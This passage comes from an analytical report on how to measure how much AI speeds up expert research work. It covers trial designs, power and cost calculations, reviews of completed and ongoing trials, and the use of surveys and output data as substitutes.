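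People are also less likely to refuse a short trial, because a few days without AI are easier to accept than a few months. A short trial is easier to supervise, which should reduce problems with unfinished tasks and time tracking. But participants have less time to learn an unfamiliar tool, and a busy specialist may find it harder to set aside three full days than to spread the same hours over two months.

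Fixed tasks would remove participants' choice of tasks, which caused much of the trouble, and would allow everyone's work to be judged by the same standard. But METR's first trial was valuable partly because it studied experts on code they knew well, which isn't possible with a common task when participants come from a dozen different projects. A within-person comparison would also require several different tasks for each participant.

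If each developer is assigned to a single condition, some have to work without AI for the entire trial. METR expects this to make selection among developers worse. Researchers should at least ask everyone to accept either condition before randomization. People who object would then drop out before assignment, which makes the sample less representative but keeps the arms comparable. If they drop out after learning that they can't use AI, only the unaided arm loses its keenest AI users.

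Someone interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested avoiding recruitment by using the staggered launches of new products. Companies often can't give a tool to everybody at once, and if they chose the order in a way unrelated to people's skill or motivation, those still waiting would serve as a control group at little cost. The comparison would also include people who would never volunteer for a study. But the delay has to be long enough to measure an effect, and it was too short at the manufacturer in the experiments by Cui and colleagues.

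### Comparing two AI models

In July 2026, METR (2026) still considered it very difficult to run an experiment that accurately estimates how much AI helps researchers. It has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned (further trained) an existing AI model.

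People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Participants in this design can't choose their tasks and have much less reason to refuse to take part. However, the design measures uplift relative to an older AI model, while the other trials measure it relative to no AI.

Researchers could in principle compare a new model with no AI by linking several trials. If one trial compared an early model with no AI, and later ones compared each new model with its predecessor, the log time ratios would add up to the total effect. But the errors would accumulate too. If each trial had a standard error of 0.079, the total would have a standard error of 0.11 after two trials and 0.25 after ten. The trials would also need similar people and tasks, and the first would still need participants who agreed to work without AI.

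Using a single fixed task also limits the conclusions. If the log of the speedup varied between research tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, a one-task trial could reliably detect a time saving across research tasks in general only if the saving were about 57 percent or more, however many people took part. The saving in the pilot was 45 percent. Adding tasks would help, but each would take another eight hours of an expert's time. As the gap between old and new models grows, participants may also become as reluctant to accept the old one as METR's developers were to work without AI.

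## Whether a well-powered trial of expert research work can be run

METR's pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show whether anyone can still run a well-powered trial of research work with and without AI. The cost of such a trial depends mostly on the size of the effect and the length of the projects. A trial that could reliably detect AI halving the time for week-long tasks would cost about $240,000, while one that could detect a 10 percent time saving on 200-hour projects would cost more than $30 million.

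### What a trial would cost

Suppose each expert does half of their tasks with AI and half without. Write s for the share of time that AI saves and σ for the noise in the log time of one task. In METR's first trial, σ was 0.62 after adjusting for the developers' forecasts (0.616 before rounding). Detecting s with 80 percent power then takes

number of tasks = (2 × 2.8 × σ / ln(1 − s))²

The table prices those tasks at $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first trial.

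| Time saving to detect | Tasks | Cost, 2-hour tasks | Cost, 40-hour tasks | Cost, 200-hour tasks | Fewest experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,070 | $321,000 | $6.4 million | $32 million | 29 |
| 25% | 144 | $43,000 | $864,000 | $4.3 million | 4 |
| 50% | 25 | $7,500 | $150,000 | $750,000 | 1 |

*Task lengths are averages over both conditions. The last column assumes that AI's effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across experts on the log scale.*

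A trial that can detect a 10 percent saving costs 43 times as much as one that can detect a 50 percent saving, and a trial of 200-hour projects costs 100 times as much as a trial of 2-hour tasks. Almost no one can therefore afford to detect small effects on long projects, although large effects on short tasks are very cheap to detect.

The costs in the table are for trials whose conclusions apply only to the people who took part. The last column gives the smallest number of experts that could provide 80 percent power for a conclusion about experts in general, even with unlimited tasks. Real trials need more experts than this. The next table accounts for variation between experts and for small samples, and it assumes workloads that busy people might accept.

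| Work per expert | To detect 10% | To detect 25% | To detect 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen 2-hour tasks | 103 experts, $460,000 | 16 experts, $72,000 | 5 experts, $23,000 |
| Four 40-hour tasks | 302 experts, $7.2 million | 43 experts, $1.0 million | 10 experts, $240,000 |
| Two 200-hour projects | 573 experts, $34 million | 79 experts, $4.7 million | 16 experts, $960,000 |

When projects are long, the number of experts needed is itself an obstacle. Detecting a 25 percent saving would take 79 experts working full time for ten weeks each, with half of that work done without AI.

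The least certain assumption is that long projects vary no more than short ones. They might vary less, because a long project consists of many steps whose delays partly cancel out. But a researcher can lose weeks to one wrong idea, and researchers probably can't predict how long a discovery will take as well as programmers can predict how long a bug fix will take. If σ were 1.0, every cost in the first table would be 2.6 times as high, and detecting a 25 percent time saving on 200-hour projects would cost about $11 million.

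The model also assumes that everyone finishes, that $150 an hour is enough to persuade people to work without AI, and that both conditions produce work of the same quality. It leaves out the costs of recruitment, reviewers and computing, and computing can be expensive in machine learning.

### Trials that have used research work

Several trials have used real research work, or something close to it.

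| Trial | Sample | What chance assigned | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning published code, 2026 | 5 researchers, 50 sessions | Sessions | Time taken | 53% less time with AI |
| AI Replication Games, 2024 | 288 researchers in 103 teams | Teams | Reproducing a published result | 94% without AI, 91% with AI assistance |
| Carrying out research ideas, 2025 | 43 researchers | Ideas | Blind review score, 1 to 10 | 4.0 for human ideas, 3.4 for AI ideas |
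| Feedback to reviewers, ICLR 2025 | Over 20,000 reviews | AI feedback | Changes to the review | 27% of reviewers revised |
| Rules for reviewers, ICML 2026 | Some of 17,886 reviewers | AI policy | Paper scores | 3.31 and 3.32 |
| Research tool for economists | 128 people planned | People | Papers and job satisfaction | Ends in June 2028 |

The smallest of these trials found the clearest benefit. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had five people try to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science by running the original code. Each person attempted ten papers, five with an AI coding agent and five without generative AI, and had up to three hours per paper. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long (p = 0.002). At $150 an hour, all 50 sessions would have cost at most $22,500.

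The standard error was 0.09 on the log scale, equivalent to a σ of about 0.32, half the noise in METR's trial. One likely reason for the lower noise is that people attempted every paper both with and without AI, so differences in difficulty largely canceled out. Another is the time limit, which cut off five of the 25 unaided sessions and probably made the effect look smaller too. With only five people, the standard error could easily be wrong by a third, but the estimate is more than eight standard errors from zero.

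The five participants were also among the study's authors, and they inevitably knew which sessions used AI. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent needed no human help after setup. The trial therefore shows that AI can take over a well-defined research chore, but not that it doubles the speed of research.

The AI Replication Games, described in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, set a similar task with 2024 versions of ChatGPT. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a result, find coding errors and propose further checks. Of the 33 teams without AI, 31 reproduced the result, so AI assistance could hardly have raised the reproduction rate. Even if all 35 AI-assisted teams had succeeded, the difference would have had a p-value of 0.23.

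The count of major coding errors had no such ceiling, and teams without AI found more of them, 1.70 on average against 0.74 for AI-assisted teams (p = 0.006). A third group, in which ChatGPT led the work with little human oversight, reproduced only 37 percent of results. Brodeur and colleagues gave participants co-authorship but no money. At $150 an hour, the participants' time would have cost up to $300,000.

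Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran the closest thing to a trial of long projects. They randomly assigned each language processing researcher an idea written by either an expert or an AI system, and each spent about 103 hours carrying it out. The trial compared sources of ideas, so it doesn't measure uplift for the researchers, but it shows the dropout and cost that long projects can involve. Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished. They earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, about $114,000 in total, and could publish the projects as their own. At $150 an hour, their time would have cost about $660,000.

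Human ideas scored 0.56 points higher overall, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.175). With 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, the minimum detectable effect was about d = 0.88. Treating all 181 reviews as independent gives p = 0.01, but each project had four or five reviews, so this makes the same mistake as counting team members as separate units.

Si and colleagues got a clearer result by subtracting the score each idea had received before anyone carried it out. AI ideas lost 1.35 points more than human ideas (p = 0.004). Si and colleagues explain that the subtraction removes differences in the quality of ideas. However, it reduces the variance only if the earlier and later scores have a correlation above about 0.5, and the correlations were mostly weak. The result became significant because the difference grew. AI ideas scored 0.79 points higher than human ideas beforehand and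 0.56 points lower afterward, a total change of 1.35. This is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the finished projects were worse.

Conferences can provide thousands of expert participants at little cost, though the treatments tend to be mild. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a trial at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which an AI system sent reviewers optional suggestions about an hour after they submitted a review. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27 percent of reviewers made changes, which lengthened their reviews by about 80 words, and evaluators judged the new versions more informative. If the others changed nothing, the average review grew by only 22 words. Detecting an effect that reaches 27 percent of people takes about 14 times as many participants as detecting the same effect in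 everyone.

In 2026, ICML, another machine learning conference, randomly assigned some reviewers to one of two policies, a ban on language models or permission to use them for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. The small effect is unsurprising, since neither policy let reviewers delegate their judgment to AI.

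Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5 percent under the looser policy. With a gap of 69 points instead of 100, a trial needs 2.1 times as many people to detect the effect of using AI. The true gap could be smaller if people were reluctant to admit breaking the ban.

The longest trial is still under way. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, registered a plan to follow PhD students and junior female economists for about two years. Half get a specialized AI research tool. The others get feedback from a general-purpose AI, and access to the tool afterward, so nobody has to work without AI. Because both groups have AI, the trial can't measure uplift over working without it.

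With 64 people per arm, the trial has 80 percent power to detect an effect of d = 0.5. If economists in the control group submit an average of two papers each over the period, with a standard deviation of 1.4, an effect of that size is a 35 percent increase in papers submitted. Correcting for the four primary outcomes raises the minimum detectable effect to about d = 0.6. The registration also lists d = 0.18 as the smallest effect detectable with 2,000 people, but the usual formula gives 0.125.

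### Getting more power from few experts

A better design can partly make up for a shortage of experts. The table shows how each option would affect a trial that needs 144 tasks to detect a 25 percent saving.

| Design | Gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 101 tasks, if paired tasks still have a correlation of 0.3 after adjusting for forecasts | Losing one task can waste its partner |
| One planned early look at the results | 123 tasks on average, or 80 if AI actually saves 50% | Up to 160 tasks, and inflated estimates when the trial stops early |
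| Shared task library | Lower design costs and known difficulty | Unfamiliar tasks that may leak or go out of date |
| Pooling small trials | Five trials with 29 tasks each can replace one with 144 | Much weaker if the effect differs between trials |
| Randomized rollout in a company | Hundreds of participants without extra pay | Noisy outcomes and a delayed launch |
| AI predictions as covariates | 115 tasks, if the correlation with actual times rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | Little, if researchers fix the predictions in advance |

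In a matched-pairs design, researchers find two similar tasks and flip a coin to decide which one gets AI. If the times within pairs have a correlation of r, the trial needs 1 − r times as many tasks as an unpaired trial. Forecasts already capture much of what makes tasks similar, so the additional gain may be small. Pairing people instead of tasks leaves fewer independent units for estimating the noise. With sixteen experts in eight pairs, the correlation has to exceed about 0.15 before pairing helps.

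**Sequential stopping.** Testing the results partway through a trial and stopping if they are significant raises the risk of a false positive, unless the threshold is stricter. Testing twice at p < 0.05 raises the risk from 5 to about 8 percent, and requiring p < 0.029 both times brings it back to 5 percent. A trial with 40-hour tasks would then cost up to $960,000 instead of $864,000, but if AI halved the time the tasks take, the trial would almost certainly stop at the first test, at a cost of $480,000.

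Stopping a trial early works well when participants do one short task after another. It saves much less if 79 people start 200-hour projects on the same day, because most of the money has been spent before any results are available. The winner's curse also applies to trials that stop early.

The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw "huge economies of scale" in several organizations building tasks together. A shared task library would also let different trials measure the same thing, which would make pooling their results more credible. One interviewee suggested having AI agents try out a study first, which could expose broken tasks before experts spend expensive hours on them.

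Reusing old unaided times as the control group would save more money, but it would answer a different question from a comparison with engineers working unaided today. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that engineers who are used to AI may now be slower without it, and gives the example of an unaided task that took 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 today. If the same task takes 5 hours with AI, the speedup is 4-fold relative to today's unaided engineers and 1.6-fold relative to those of 2024, and both figures are legitimate.

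A hierarchical model can pool several small trials. Five trials, each as precise as METR's first, could together reliably detect a 9 percent saving if AI has the same effect in all of them. If the effect varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.15, the smallest saving they could reliably detect rises to 19 percent, and detecting a 10 percent saving would take 21 trials. Five trials are also too few to estimate this variation well, so the result would depend on the prior.

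**Randomized rollouts.** Suppose a company introducing a tool in stages gives it first to 500 of its 1,000 researchers, chosen at random. If their output varied as much as pull requests did at Microsoft, one week of data could reliably detect a 31 percent increase. Eight weeks of data could detect an increase of about 23 percent if each person's weekly outputs had a correlation of 0.5. But colleagues would probably share what they learned, and randomizing whole teams to prevent that would reduce the power again.

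At AI companies, a rollout can usually compare a new tool only with an older one. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system, found that 713 of 739 development tasks had involved AI, so researchers there have hardly any unaided work to use as a comparison.

**AI predictions.** Before randomization, a model could read each task description and predict how long the task will take or how well the project will turn out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. Poor predictions wouldn't bias a randomized comparison, but they wouldn't help much. Using AI predictions seems the best value of the six options, since it costs almost nothing and researchers could test it on METR's public data first. But it can't reduce the variation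 in AI's effect between experts.

### Is a trial worth running?

The optimistic argument is that the large speedups people report would be easy to detect if they were real. The median speedup reported in METR's survey of technical workers was threefold. If that were the true effect, about a dozen tasks would be enough to detect it, at a cost of $72,000 if the tasks averaged 40 hours each. Nadgir and colleagues got a convincing result with five people. A trial that failed to find a threefold speedup would also be informative, because even small trials can rule out very large effects.

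AI companies have enough researchers to run a more ambitious trial. METR notes that Anthropic reported a poll of 130 people when it introduced its model Claude Mythos. If 130 people each did two 40-hour tasks, one with AI and one without, the company could reliably detect a 20 percent time saving. The tasks would take 10,400 hours, but the company would need most of that work done anyway. If AI halved the time, the unaided tasks would take about 3,500 hours longer than they would with AI, which would cost $520,000 at METR's rate. That is a modest cost for a company that bases major decisions on how much AI speeds up its research, although the company may be more concerned about the delay than the wages.

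One reason to doubt that such a trial can be run is that research quality is hard to score, and faster research is worth little if it is worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

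Averaging several reviews is a fairly cheap way to reduce the noise from random disagreement between reviewers. If half the variance of a single score is noise, a trial needs twice as many projects as it would with a noise-free score. If it averages four independent scores per project, it needs only 25 percent more. Si and colleagues paid $50 per review, which is very little compared with the cost of a 100-hour project.

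It is much harder to make sure the scores measure what matters. Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers to grade AI agents' attempts at questions that the researchers had just spent months answering themselves. These reviewers could judge the work in depth, and they rejected both papers the agents wrote. But the grading took so much expert time that the study covered only those two papers, and the reviewers knew AI had written them.

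Finding people for the control group may be the harder practical problem. In the ICML trial, half of the reviewers asked were happy with either policy and a third preferred to be allowed AI, which is somewhat encouraging. But giving up AI for a few reviews is a small sacrifice compared with giving it up for ten weeks of research. A company can assign its staff to work without AI, but it can't easily make them try as hard as they would with it.

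The most fundamental doubt is whether time saved is the right thing to measure. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before AI, the speedup on the tasks they choose now, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents, which take an hour each, and four hours writing code, which takes five hours per piece. AI cuts the time for a piece of code to one hour and doesn't help with documents. The engineer still divides the day equally and now finishes four documents and four pieces of code.

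| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (4 documents, 0.8 pieces of code) | 8 hours | 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value, if it is √(documents × code) | 1.8 | 4 | 124% |
| Time for the new tasks (4 documents, 4 pieces of code) | 24 hours | 8 hours | 200% |

The speedup on old tasks understates AI's benefit because it leaves out the gain from shifting toward work that AI has made faster, while the speedup on new tasks overstates it by including work that wasn't worth doing when it took longer. METR calls an extreme case of such work a "Cadillac task", one that people do only because AI has made it quick. The true benefit lies between the two speedups if people choose their tasks sensibly and know how much AI helps with each, but METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do.

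The choice of tasks determines which of these quantities a trial measures, so adding participants can't solve this problem. Researchers could instead assign people to work with or without AI for months, let them choose their tasks, and count what they produce. The economists' trial does something similar with two AI tools. This design comes closer to measuring value, but it is less precise than timing many tasks per person, and the number of papers submitted is only a rough measure of value.

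### Surveys and output data as substitutes

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and researchers can use them to ask about value directly. In METR's survey, the median estimated increase in value ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold across three differently worded questions, compared with threefold for speed. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected that figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

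With 349 respondents, chance is a minor concern, but the answers could still be far off. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent when it had added 19 percent, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents did the same, their reported threefold speedup would be twofold, and a reported 1.4-fold increase in value would disappear. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to different people, newer tools or questions about value. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. It could see the work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

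Output data don't depend on people's ability to imagine working without AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers more than a twofold uplift.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much code contributes to research. If code and everything else have equal weight, as in the engineer's example, producing eight times as much code with everything else unchanged multiplies value by √8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of one fifth, value is multiplied by 8^0.2, or about 1.5. Output data also have no control group, so they mix the effect of AI with changes in staff, priorities and what people consider worth merging. They seem better than surveys for showing that something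 has changed, but not much better for showing how valuable the change is.

These substitutes would be more useful if researchers checked them against a trial of the same people. METR knows of only one study that has compared survey answers with experimental results, and that is its own first trial. A company could survey all of its researchers about the time AI saves them, then choose 43 at random to do four 40-hour tasks each, two with AI and two without. For about $1 million, it could estimate the gap between the average answer and the measured effect to within a factor of about 1.2. It could then correct the other researchers' answers, at least for similar work and until the tools changed.
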